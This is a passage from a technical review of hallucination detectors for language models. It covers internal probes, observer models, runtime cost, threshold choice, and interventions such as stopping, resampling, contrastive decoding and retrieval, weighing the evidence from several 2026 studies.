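The best of these probes has an AUC of 0.894 on RAGTruth's test answers. Longer answers have more room for errors, but length explains little of the probe's success. Length alone has an AUC of 0.664, and the probe's AUC is still 0.881 when only answers of similar length are compared.

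Pooling the answers of six generators raises the score more. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe could raise its score a lot by recognizing which model wrote the text. A score based only on the generator's identity would have an AUC of 0.72, calculated from the six hallucination rates. The probe's AUC averaged 0.857 when the researchers computed it separately for each generator, which is a fairer measure of how well it detects errors.

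The probes were also retrained without one generator's answers, to test how well they would work on a new model. Performance fell by at most about 0.02 in several versions of this test. But all six generators date from 2023, so a current model might differ from them more than they differ from each other.

The probe's alarm threshold carried over less well than its ranking. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinate in only about 10% of cases, its AUC was still 0.81 to 0.82, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 for all the generators together. Some of this gap is unavoidable because rare errors lower precision, but a good AUC on a new model still doesn't mean that the old threshold will be usable.

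New datasets were harder than new generators. On HaluEval, another collection of labeled answers, the same probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The probes may have done poorly on dialogue because RAGTruth has none. But RAGTruth does have summaries, so training on the same type of task wasn't enough for them to do well on HaluEval's summaries.

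### Finding where an error starts

*External Observers May See More Clearly* tests whether an observer model can locate errors better than the model that generated the text. Its detectors label each token as the start of a hallucinated span, the continuation of one, or neither. In the main comparison, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) reads answers that Mistral-7B wrote from RAGTruth documents. The table gives average precision for finding the first token of each hallucinated span, where guessing scores 0.005.

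| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each token | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT encoder with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

A *conditional random field* (CRF) scores whole sequences of labels, so it can rule out impossible sequences, such as one with a continuation label but no start label before it. Adding a CRF improves results for SmolLM2 but worsens them for Mistral.

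These differences are too small to support the paper's title. The test set has only 57 tokens that start a hallucinated span, and the researchers trained each classifier only once. When they replaced their carefully chosen layers with random ones, the simplest classifier's average precision on SmolLM2's own answers rose from 0.330 to 0.380. That increase is more than twice the gap between SmolLM2's best score and Mistral's best score (0.021).

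The lead was larger when Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, read SmolLM2's answers. It scored 0.471, compared with 0.362 for the same type of classifier on SmolLM2's own hidden states. But Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so this may be another case of a stronger observer doing better. The comparison with Mistral is better evidence that a much smaller observer can come close to the generator, although both were poor at finding where errors start.

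### Why the results differ

The favorable results mostly come from tests that changed only one thing. Obeso and colleagues, for example, changed the model that generated the text but kept the same prompts, annotator and definition of an error. Vaddi and Vaddi, by contrast, changed the questions, the answer format and the definition of an error together.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the signal can differ greatly between datasets. For each dataset, it computed the direction from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of hallucinated ones. The cosine similarity between the directions for different datasets was never above 0.154, an angle of at least 81 degrees. Two random directions would average about 0.013, so the datasets have only a little in common.

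Suppose a probe using the right direction separates the two groups by two standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.92. If the spread is the same in every direction, a probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.154 with the right one would separate them by only 0.31 standard deviations. Its AUC would be about 0.59, close to Vaddi and Vaddi's average for mismatched tasks.

The datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or each may have its own quirks of formatting and labeling. The paper favors the first explanation because directions computed within one dataset are much more alike than directions from different datasets. But examples from one dataset also share formatting and labeling quirks, so this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

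Training labels also matter, because a probe that learns to detect factual errors is not necessarily good at detecting ungrounded content. *Grounding Probes* trained some probes to judge whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, with no source document. These had up to 28 times as many training examples as the RAGTruth probes, but their AUCs on RAGTruth were only 0.64 to 0.72. The two kinds of probe also differed in other ways, such as the layer they read, but in a closer comparison the correctness probes' AUCs were still 0.08 to 0.21 lower than those of the RAGTruth probes.

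The detector and the variety of its training data probably also contribute. A classifier that relies on a few neurons has few other signals to use if those neurons behave differently on a new task, whereas a LoRA probe can adjust most of the model during training. Obeso and colleagues also trained on answers about many subjects, while Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier on a single dataset. TokenHD improved on code after training on both subjects, which suggests that variety helps. But no one has varied the task, labels, detector and answer length one at a time, so it's unclear how much each matters.

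### Whether the signal belongs to the generator

An observer has no access to the generator's hidden states. If it detects errors almost as well as a probe on those states, most of the useful signal must be recoverable from the text and the observer's stored knowledge, and not only from information exclusive to the generator, such as its uncertainty about a date.

This is not surprising for ungrounded content, because any capable reader can check the answer against the evidence in the document, but it is more interesting for invented names and dates. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model.

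A simpler explanation is that models tend to lack information about the same subjects. If few web pages mention an actor, Llama and Mistral will both have learned little about him. Signs that Llama has learned little about the actor then predict that Mistral's birth date for him is wrong, even if Llama can't supply the right date. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on any model, were enough on their own to predict many errors about obscure subjects.

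The generator may still have some information that observers lack. The loss of 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe reads another model's text could reflect such information, but it could also come from differences in writing style. An average over all errors is also a poor test for this information, which should be most useful when a model writes "Arctic fox" despite having answered "polar bear" every time before. That model then has an internal conflict that another model reading the answer may lack. Testing this would require comparing the generator's own probe with an equally capable observer on such errors, which none of these studies did.

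An observer model is also less useful as a second check when it has the same knowledge gaps as the generator. If both models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the observer's own knowledge won't help it detect the false statement.

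## Speed, timing and false alarms in a running system

An observer model must process every token the generator writes, so using one can double the computation. A linear probe on the generator's hidden states avoids nearly all of this extra computation. Both methods raise alarms on individual words, and an operator needs to know how soon those alarms come and how many are correct.

### Added computation

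A model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes, or about 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications, about one two-millionth of that. Obeso and colleagues reasonably call this overhead negligible.

The table shows the same rule applied to an 8-billion-parameter generator that reads a 2,000-token document and writes a 500-token answer. The figures were calculated from parameter counts, not measured.

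| Detector | Added computation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the generator | under 0.0001% |
| LoRA probe, adapters active in the generator | under 1% |
| LoRA probe, run separately from an unchanged generator | about 100% |
| Observer model with 8 billion parameters | about 100% |
| Encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, run once at the end | 5% |
| Same encoder, run again after every token | about 2,250% |

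The LoRA figure assumes adapters the same size as in the earlier example, where 131,000 new entries supplement a matrix of 16.8 million. Engineers can remove even this overhead by adding the adapters' product to the frozen matrix once, before the model runs. The generator then always runs with modified weights.

Running the encoder after every 20 tokens would still add about 113%. LettucePrevent, which reads only from left to right and so processes each token once, would add about 1%.

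A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but the generator has to produce them one at a time. A single check at the end therefore takes much less time than generating the answer did, although by then the user may have read most of it.

When a detector extracts claims and checks them by search, much of the delay comes from waiting for searches and other models. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. At ten claims per sentence and three searches per claim, a 20-sentence answer would need 600 searches. Many can run in parallel, but none can start until its sentence is complete. Claude took about 45 seconds to label one long answer with web search, while a generator that writes 50 tokens per second would finish a 500-token answer in 10 seconds.

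### A probe inside the serving software

In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay that a probe causes on a server. The team, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, built the probe into SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, and released versions of it for 29 open models.

SingProbe reads hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer and passes them through a small attention block and a linear classifier. It produces ten scores for each token. Eight classify the user's request, one estimates whether the answer so far is unsafe, and one estimates whether it contains a hallucination. The version for Ling-3.0-flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, has about 5 million parameters. Using three layers instead of just the last raised the AUC for hallucinations from 0.775 to 0.796, and using eight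 raised it only to 0.799.

The training labels cover whole answers, so every token of a hallucinated answer has the label "hallucinated", even if most of the answer is correct. Cui and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the tokens in the loss:

weight of token i = exp(β · pᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(β · pⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the token's current score and T is a constant. The factor β stays near 0 when the scores are similar, which gives every token nearly the same weight, and rises to at most 1 as they spread out. Suppose four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, with β at 1 and a made-up T of 0.2. The last token then gets 95% of the weight, so training does little to raise the first three scores if the answer is hallucinated, and mainly lowers the 0.9 if the answer is correct.

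This resembles the span-max loss with the whole answer as one span. But the labels don't show where the error is, so a high score on a token means the answer so far probably contains an error, though the token itself may be fine.

Cui and colleagues measured the delay by sending Ling-3.0-flash requests of 8,192 tokens and having it write 1,024 tokens for each, with 1 to 32 requests running at once. The probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%. It had no clear effect on the wait for the first token when it ran only on the answer, but increased that wait by 0.9% to 2.3% when it also processed the request. At 50 tokens per second, a 0.45% increase would add less than a tenth of a second to a 1,024-token answer.

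The team also ran what it calls an online test, in which the model wrote its own answers to questions from seven benchmarks while the probe scored them. Another language model judged whether each answer was hallucinated by comparing it with a reference answer. The average AUC was 0.73 for Ling-3.0-flash and 0.68 for a smaller model. For Ling-3.0-flash, it ranged from 0.86 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, to 0.49, about chance level, on a set of reasoning puzzles.

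These results come from the developers' own tests on benchmark questions and don't show how the probe performs on real users' requests. Each answer also received only one score, so the tests don't measure whether the probe can find a wrong date in a long biography. The report's false positive rate of 0.01% on harmless requests applies to the score for unsafe content, and an operator shouldn't expect a similar rate from the hallucination score.

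Probes on all 29 models scored the same prewritten answers from six other benchmarks. The average AUC was 0.76 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.82 for the best model, which has 753 billion. A small observer may therefore offer a good trade-off between accuracy and compute for judging whole answers, though its lack of stored knowledge could matter more when checking individual names and dates.

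### Warnings before the answer

Some detectors can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the hidden states from a middle layer to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They report that it adds less than 0.1% to the computation for each token. Judging by parameter count, that figure fits their smallest network, which has 3 million parameters compared with the model's 7 billion, but their largest has 37 million and would add about 0.5%.

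Giving the detector the answer as well as the question raised its AUC by only 1 to 7 points on a scale of 100, across three models and four sets of questions. A second test used answers from Qwen2.5-7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that often require several steps of reasoning. The detector was trained on complete answers, then given only the first part of each test answer. Its AUC rose steadily as it received more of the answer, and was 4.9 points higher with the complete answer than with the first 5%.

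In the main experiment on the same model and questions, the AUC was 82.2 with the question alone and 87.1 with the answer, also a difference of 4.9. The first 5% of an answer therefore seems to add almost nothing to a prediction based on the question alone. Most of the detector's ability to predict errors comes from recognizing questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, point out that before generation there is usually no definite outcome to predict, because the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They sample ten answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong:

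target = (number of wrong answers) / 10

If six of the ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.6, but even a perfect probe couldn't predict whether the next answer would be wrong. On SQuAD, the best probe that used only the question scored 0.5 to 10.8 AUC points below the best method that could use the answer, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the gap reached 13.9 points.

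A warning of this kind can be useful for a short question, because the operator can send the question to a stronger model. It is much less useful for a biography, because a score based only on the request can't show which names and dates in the biography are false.

### The first token of a false span

The same limit applies within an answer, since the score at "December" is only a prediction about an unfinished date. Each score also comes one step late, because the generator computes a token's hidden state when it processes that token to choose the next one. Software that displays each token immediately will therefore show "1949" before the probe scores it.

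Span-max hides these differences in timing. Suppose two detectors score the tokens of Flaherty's false birth date as follows:

| Detector | "December" | "18" | comma | "1949" | Span-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.8, detector A flags the date at its first token and detector B at its last, but both get the same credit on a span-max benchmark. At any threshold, the share of false entities that a detector flags at the first token can't be higher than its span-max recall. Obeso and colleagues' best probes have a recall of roughly 70%, so at the same threshold they flag at most about 70% of false entities at the first token. The share may be much lower, because the span-max loss doesn't reward a high score on the first token in particular.

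The wait is usually short, because nine in ten labelled spans had 13 tokens or fewer. At 50 tokens per second, a model generates 13 tokens in about a quarter of a second. If the operator delayed the display by slightly more than that, the detector could finish scoring most entities before the user saw them.

Some errors become apparent only after the span has ended. A biography might name "Joe Kelly", for example, and only later give the show title that reveals the name is wrong. A streaming probe can't revise its score for the name, since the hidden state there doesn't change, so it can raise the alarm only at the title or later. A post-hoc detector could go back and mark the name.

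Cui and colleagues built a benchmark that directly tests when detectors flag unsafe content. A language model read each answer one sentence at a time, along with the preceding text, and marked the first point where the answer became unsafe. People then checked 210 of the answers. A good detector should give low scores before the marked point and high scores after it. In existing datasets, the harmful part usually starts almost at once, and a detector can appear fast just by reacting to the request, so the researchers added harmless introductions to some unsafe answers.

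SingProbe had a token-level AUC of 0.96 on this benchmark, but only for its unsafe-content score. The closest result for factual errors comes from a medical version, SingProbe-Med. On harmful answers, its first alarm came at or before the first confirmable error in 55% of cases. That figure would include any alarm that came early for an unrelated reason.

### What the reader would see

Suppose an answer contains 64 checkable entities, and assume that 13 of them are false. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would correctly flag about 9 of the false entities (13 × 0.70), miss the other 4, and wrongly flag about 5 of the 51 true ones (51 × 0.10). The reader would see about 14 alarms, and 64% of them would be correct.

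Precision falls quickly if the generator makes fewer mistakes:

| False entities out of 64 (assumed) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 64% |
| 6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 10% |

With three false entities, a reader who checked every flagged item would find about three correct ones for each error and might soon stop checking.

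If 13 of the 64 entities were false, about 8% of the unflagged ones would be false, compared with 20% of all entities. An unflagged entity would therefore be more likely than average to be correct, but a reader still couldn't treat it as verified.

These figures leave out alarms on ordinary words, because Obeso and colleagues score only the labelled entities. If the answer had another 700 tokens outside those entities and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, the reader would see three or four more false alarms.

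### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Obeso and colleagues' main results give recall only at a 10% false positive rate, but a simple model can estimate the rest of the curve. If the scores of true and false entities follow two normal distributions with the same spread, 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate implies an AUC of 0.90, close to what the best probes achieve. The model then gives these estimates for the answer with 13 false entities:

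| False positive rate | Estimated recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 9.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 64% |
| 5% | 56% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 74% |
| 1% | 30% | 3.9 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 88% |

The estimate for a 1% false positive rate may be too optimistic. For SingProbe-Med, the same model would predict 20% recall at that rate, but Cui and colleagues measured 12%.

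The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. With 13 false entities, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% catches about 5.2 more errors and adds about 4.6 false alarms, so the looser threshold is better if a missed error is at least about as harmful as a false alarm. With only three false entities, the same change catches 1.2 more errors and adds 5.5 false alarms, so the looser threshold is better only if a missed error is more than four times as harmful.

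An operator who wants correct answers to stay free of alarms needs a very strict threshold. If false alarms were independent, a 10% false alarm rate per entity would leave only about one in 850 fully correct 64-entity answers unmarked. Leaving half of them unmarked would require a rate of about 1.1%.

The operator also has to set the threshold on text from the model in use, since thresholds often don't carry over between models. For a 1% false positive rate, the operator collects supported entities from that model's answers and chooses the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 supported entities, only ten would exceed the threshold, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The uncertainty would be greater if several of the ten came from the same answer.

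## Stopping, regenerating or editing the text when the detector fires

Once an operator has set a threshold, the software needs a rule for what to do when a token's score exceeds it. It can stop generating, go back and regenerate the text, choose among several continuations, look up evidence, or correct the text. Each action needs something different from the detector and can fail differently.

| Action | What the detector must supply | How it can fail |
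|---|---|---|
| Stop and abstain | an alarm before the reader sees the error | correct text disappears along with the error |
| Go back and resample | the place where the error starts | the model may not know the right answer |
| Choose among continuations | a ranking of the candidates | every candidate may be wrong |
| Look up evidence | an alarm, and enough text to search for | the search may find nothing, or the wrong page |
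| Correct the words | the exact span | a score doesn't contain the right answer |

### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". The scores came from LoRA probes trained with the strong KL penalty, which leaves the model's writing almost unchanged.

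Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The table converts the results for all five models into answers per 100 questions, before and after applying the rule.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 23.9 → 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 89.9 → 97.8 |
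| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 70.5 → 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 40.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 20.6 → 88.8 |

With the 70B model, the rule reduces wrong answers from about 55 to 9 (83%) and correct ones from about 21 to 10 (55%). Across the five models, it removes 80% to 87% of the wrong answers and 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too great for users who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

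With the rule, the 70B model gives about 45 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer correct ones, so the rule is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one. That is probably true for questions about drug doses but may not be for a pub quiz.

The loss is surprisingly large for a probe of this type, since the 70B model's LoRA probe had an AUC of 0.98 on TriviaQA. Stopping 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones implies an AUC of only about 0.72, assuming the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. One likely reason for the gap is that the TriviaQA test left out borderline questions. It also scored only the words that answered the question, whereas a high score on any token could halt a SimpleQA answer.

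### Stopping a long answer

SimpleQA's answers are short, so halting one loses at most one fact, and the test doesn't show how the same rule would affect a biography. In the earlier example of a 64-entity answer with 13 false entities, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag about 22% of the entities. If the errors are spread evenly and the alarms are independent, the first alarm would come at the fourth or fifth entity on average, and 36% of first alarms would be false.

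Deleting only the flagged entities would preserve much more of the answer:

| Rule | True entities left | False entities left | Share of remaining entities that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51 | 13 | 20% |
| Delete the flagged entities | 46 | 4 | 8% |
| Stop at the first flagged entity | 3.2 | 0.3 | 8% |

Stopping when the detector fires and deleting flagged entities both leave text in which 8% of the entities are false, because the reader sees only unflagged entities. But stopping loses 94% of the true entities while deleting loses 10%, a difference that the error rate alone doesn't show.

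Deleting the false date, though, requires the detector to find where it starts and ends, while halting requires only one high score anywhere in it. If only "1949" is removed, the remaining "December 18" may still be wrong, and removing the whole date may leave a sentence that no longer makes sense.

### Trying again

Instead of deleting the date, the software can return to the word before it and have the model generate the date again. This can work if the model learned the date but sampled a wrong token by chance, but it can't be expected to work if the model never learned the date.

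Simhi and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, with six answers per question, gives a rough idea of how often each case occurs. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong every time on 31% of the questions and gave both right and wrong answers on only 3%. So for about nine in ten of the questions it got wrong at least once, it never gave a correct answer in six tries, and a seventh would rarely help.

Regenerating flagged text also gives the detector more chances to miss an error. Suppose the model doesn't know a date and invents a new one on each attempt, and the detector has an independent 70% chance of catching each invention. With one attempt, a false date gets through 30% of the time. With up to four attempts, keeping the first unflagged one, that rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Limiting the number of attempts and abstaining if all of them are flagged reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

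### Choosing among several continuations

The software can also generate several continuations at once and keep the one with the lowest risk. Chuang and colleagues do this with Lookback Lens. The model samples several short chunks, and the classifier scores each one from its lookback ratios. The software appends the chunk that looks best supported, then repeats the process.

This requires only a ranking, so the operator doesn't have to set a threshold, but the ranking may be poor. Lookback Lens had an AUC of 0.66 for eight-token windows on a new task, which means it would rank a supported window above a hallucinated one about two times in three. That AUC compares windows from different answers, and ranking continuations of the same sentence could be easier or harder.

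A chunk that copies a dull sentence from the document may also score better than one that correctly combines two facts. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to count the correct details in the finished answers as well as the unsupported ones.

*SingProbe Technical Report* tests candidate selection using a score for harmful content instead of hallucination. The researchers sampled 24 different 64-token continuations for each of 16 unfinished answers. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each continuation, then had the model complete each one eight times, producing 3,072 completed answers. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

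When the researchers discarded continuations at random, about 76% of the remaining ones were unsafe. Discarding the half with the highest probe scores lowered the rate to 53%, the same as a perfect ranking would have achieved. Discarding 90% lowered it to about 22%, whereas a perfect ranking would have brought it close to zero. The probe was thus better at finding the worst continuations than the best ones.

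However, the researchers chose the 16 unfinished answers because earlier tests had shown that each could continue safely or unsafely. If a model doesn't know a birth date, all 24 continuations may contain a false date, and even a perfect ranking could only pick the least specific continuation.

### Repairing words as the model writes

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, combine candidate selection with resampling. Their method needs no labels and no trained probe. At each step, the model proposes several tokens, and each one gets a score:

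score = 0.6 · cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 · p

Here h is the candidate's hidden state in the second-to-last layer, h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, cos is their cosine similarity, and p is the probability the model gives the candidate. A high score means low risk, so the software drops candidates that score below 0.4 and keeps the best remaining one.

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment, which also gets a score. Half of the segment's score comes from the token scores, 30% from how smoothly the hidden states change between neighboring tokens, and 20% from the segment's similarity to the input. The software keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For segments in between, it finds the lowest-scoring token and has the model rewrite that token and its two neighbors, up to three times.

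The text after the repair stays unchanged, which saves computation but can leave the answer inconsistent. If the model replaces a wrong birth year, a later sentence may still give an age based on the old one.

Finally, the software groups similar segments, picks one from each group and joins them into candidate answers. It scores each candidate for factual support (F) and coherence (L) and combines the two:

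total = F · L / (F + L − F · L)

The total must reach 0.7. Two scores of 0.8 give only 0.67, so an answer with equal scores needs about 0.82 on both. If no candidate passes within two rounds, the system returns "cannot answer".

The token score can miss an error when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong token. Suppose the model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9 and the right year 0.05, and both have a similarity of 0.8 to the preceding text. The wrong year scores 0.84 and the right one 0.50. Both pass the threshold, and the method keeps the wrong year, just as the unmodified model would.

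Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on questions about supplied texts, such as financial reports and accounts of football games. Their F1 measures word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, unlike a detector's F1. On seven test sets, Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best competing method reached 34.7. The paper calls this lead a relative improvement of up to 16.3%, but it is 16.3 points, or a relative gain of 47%. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 44.3 to 54.0.

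These scores don't measure how many hallucinations the method removed. In one example, a passage says that Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question asks how many yards he scored, and the reference answer is 61. Three competing methods replied that the passage didn't give enough information, and two replied 148. All five got an F1 of 0, whether they abstained or gave a wrong number. Token-Guard's correct answer got 66.7 because its wording differed from the reference.

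Much of the improvement also comes from special prompts that Zhu and colleagues wrote for the datasets, which tell the model, for example, to use only numbers and names that appear in the passage. Removing these prompts lowered the average F1 on two of the test sets from 56.2 to 43.9. The best competing method, guided decoding, averages 39.1 on the same two sets, so Token-Guard's lead falls from 17 points to 5 without the prompts. Removing the token scores lowered the average more, to 37.3.

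Token-Guard's main results don't include how often it returned "cannot answer" or how many correct details its answers lost. However, an evaluation of answer quality rated it slightly lower on conciseness, which suggests that it doesn't succeed by writing less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't make up for missing knowledge, which they say is why it gained less on medical questions. With a 3B model on RAGTruth, Token-Guard scored 15.7, while the same model scored 32.7 with step-by-step reasoning alone.

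The method is also slow, averaging 113 seconds and 12,100 tokens per answer on four of the test sets, compared with about 10 seconds and 780 tokens for step-by-step reasoning. The last stage can discard or rearrange segments, so an operator couldn't safely show users the text as the model writes it.

### Steering the next words

A milder intervention changes the next-token probabilities for a while and then lets the model continue normally. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes such a system, SingProbe-Med, for a medical model with 100 billion parameters. It uses four scores, which estimate

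- whether the text makes a medically important claim
- whether the answer as a whole is heading toward a harmful conclusion
- whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens
- whether an error has just become confirmable.

The system intervenes only if the text makes a medically important claim. The score for the whole answer must also be high, or it must be moderate and one of the two timing scores must be high.

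The intervention is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which compares the model with a version that is more likely to make mistakes. Cui and colleagues used low-rank adapters to train a second version of the model on medical errors, such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for a particular group of patients. Before each new token, both versions score the candidates, and the software combines the scores:

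new score = (1 + α) · normal model's score − α · error-prone model's score

Suppose α is 2. The normal model gives a wrong dose a score of 2.0 and the right dose 1.8, so it ranks the wrong one higher. The error-prone model gives them 3.0 and 1.0. The new scores are 3 × 2.0 − 2 × 3.0 = 0 for the wrong dose and 3 × 1.8 − 2 × 1.0 = 3.4 for the right one, so the right dose now ranks higher.

The software uses only the normal model's 50 or 100 most likely tokens, depending on the setting. It can therefore promote a correct dose that the model already gives a reasonable probability, but it can't supply one that the model gives almost no probability.

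Cui and colleagues compared answers to the same medical prompts with and without the intervention. One version of the intervention continued until the system's release conditions were met, and the other lasted at most 64 tokens.

| Change in the answer | Until released | At most 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Error became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Error became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Safe answer became wrong or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

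Only about one erroneous answer in eight became safe. Roughly as many became "uncertain", which could mean that the model hedged or left out the dose. The tests didn't measure answer length or count correct medical details, so it isn't clear how much useful advice disappeared.

The report also gives these percentages for only the answers in which the system intervened. Together, the two sets imply that it intervened in about 83% of the erroneous answers and 27% of the safe ones. This is a much looser setting than the 10% false positive rate at which the report gives a recall of 52%. Reducing interventions in safe answers would therefore also reduce the number of repairs.

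Whether the system repairs more answers than it damages depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If 30 of 100 answers are erroneous and 70 are safe, it repairs about 3.8 and damages about 1.3. If only 5 are erroneous, it repairs 0.6 and damages 1.7. Repairs equal damage when about 13% of the answers are erroneous, assuming the measured rates stay the same.

Better evidence supports intervening selectively rather than all the time. With contrastive decoding always on, the model's score fell from 66.7 to 60.0 on the AIME math competition and from 52.1 to 46.2 on Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult user requests. SingProbe-Med never intervened on either test, so both scores stayed the same. Selective intervention is also faster. Running both versions of the model throughout raised the average time per request from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds, while Cui and colleagues estimate 39.2 seconds for the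 64-token version.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

An intervention that lasts for several words needs a rule for ending as well as starting. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it would switch the intervention on and off every few tokens. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher threshold to start and a lower one to stop. The system works with models that describe images, where a typical hallucination is an object, such as a dog, that isn't in the picture.

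Suppose the intervention starts above 0.70 and stops below 0.60, and successive scores are 0.72, 0.66, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. A single threshold of 0.70 would turn the intervention on, off, on and off again, while the two thresholds keep it on until the score reaches 0.58. HALMES also requires the score to stay past a threshold for a set number of steps before switching, so that one unusual token doesn't trigger the intervention.

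HALMES computes its score with a small neural network whose input is attention patterns over the most recent tokens, such as how much attention goes to the image. Hu and colleagues trained the network on the text leading up to each object noun, so the score can rise before the model names the object. When the score is high, HALMES turns on an existing contrastive decoding method. Most such methods compare the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a distorted image or prompt.

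The evidence for separate thresholds is thin. Hu and colleagues tried four gaps between them and measured the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object:

| Gap between thresholds | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| 0 (a single threshold) | 41% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 46% |

Only a gap of 0.10 did better than a single threshold. Slightly smaller and larger gaps both did worse for no obvious reason, so the result may be partly chance. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests a test set of only about 100 images.

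The evidence for choosing when to intervene is stronger. HALMES turned contrastive decoding on for about 70% of tokens, so Hu and colleagues compared HALMES with turning contrastive decoding on for a random 70%. They averaged the results over five contrastive decoding methods on 100 images. *Coverage* is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Intervention | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Coverage |
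|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Every token | 13.1% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% of tokens | 14.6% | 40.8% |
| HALMES | 12.3% | 44.8% |

Random timing removed the benefit of the intervention, while HALMES increased it. The higher coverage is equally important, because a model could avoid hallucinated objects by describing less of the picture. Neither Token-Guard's tests nor SingProbe-Med's included a comparable measure.

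Coverage results were less consistent in a larger test on 500 images. Compared with intervening at every token, HALMES reduced the share of hallucinated objects in all ten combinations of model and method, but coverage fell in four of them, by up to 1.9 points. In sample-by-sample comparisons, HALMES rescued around 60% of the descriptions that constant intervention had made worse, but also worsened some that constant intervention had improved.

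These results may not carry over to facts the model recalls from memory. The image in the model's input makes the right answer available, and the intervention can make the model rely on the image more. A request for a biography includes no such evidence.

### Looking up evidence and correcting the text

Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned. In FLARE, a method from 2023, the model drafted its next sentence, and if the draft contained a low-probability token, the software searched for documents and had the model regenerate the sentence. Another method from the same year checked low-confidence phrases against search results and corrected the sentence before the model continued.

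Both methods rely on token probabilities, so they won't start a search when a model confidently repeats an invented name. A probe on the hidden states would probably be a better trigger in long answers.

False alarms do less damage here than in the other interventions, because a true detail that triggers a search can stay in the answer if the search confirms it, so a looser threshold makes sense. In the 64-entity answer, checking every entity would take 64 searches. The detector with 70% recall would trigger about 14 searches and find 9 of the errors. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, raising the false positive rate to 30% would raise recall to about 90%, so 27 searches would find about 12 errors.

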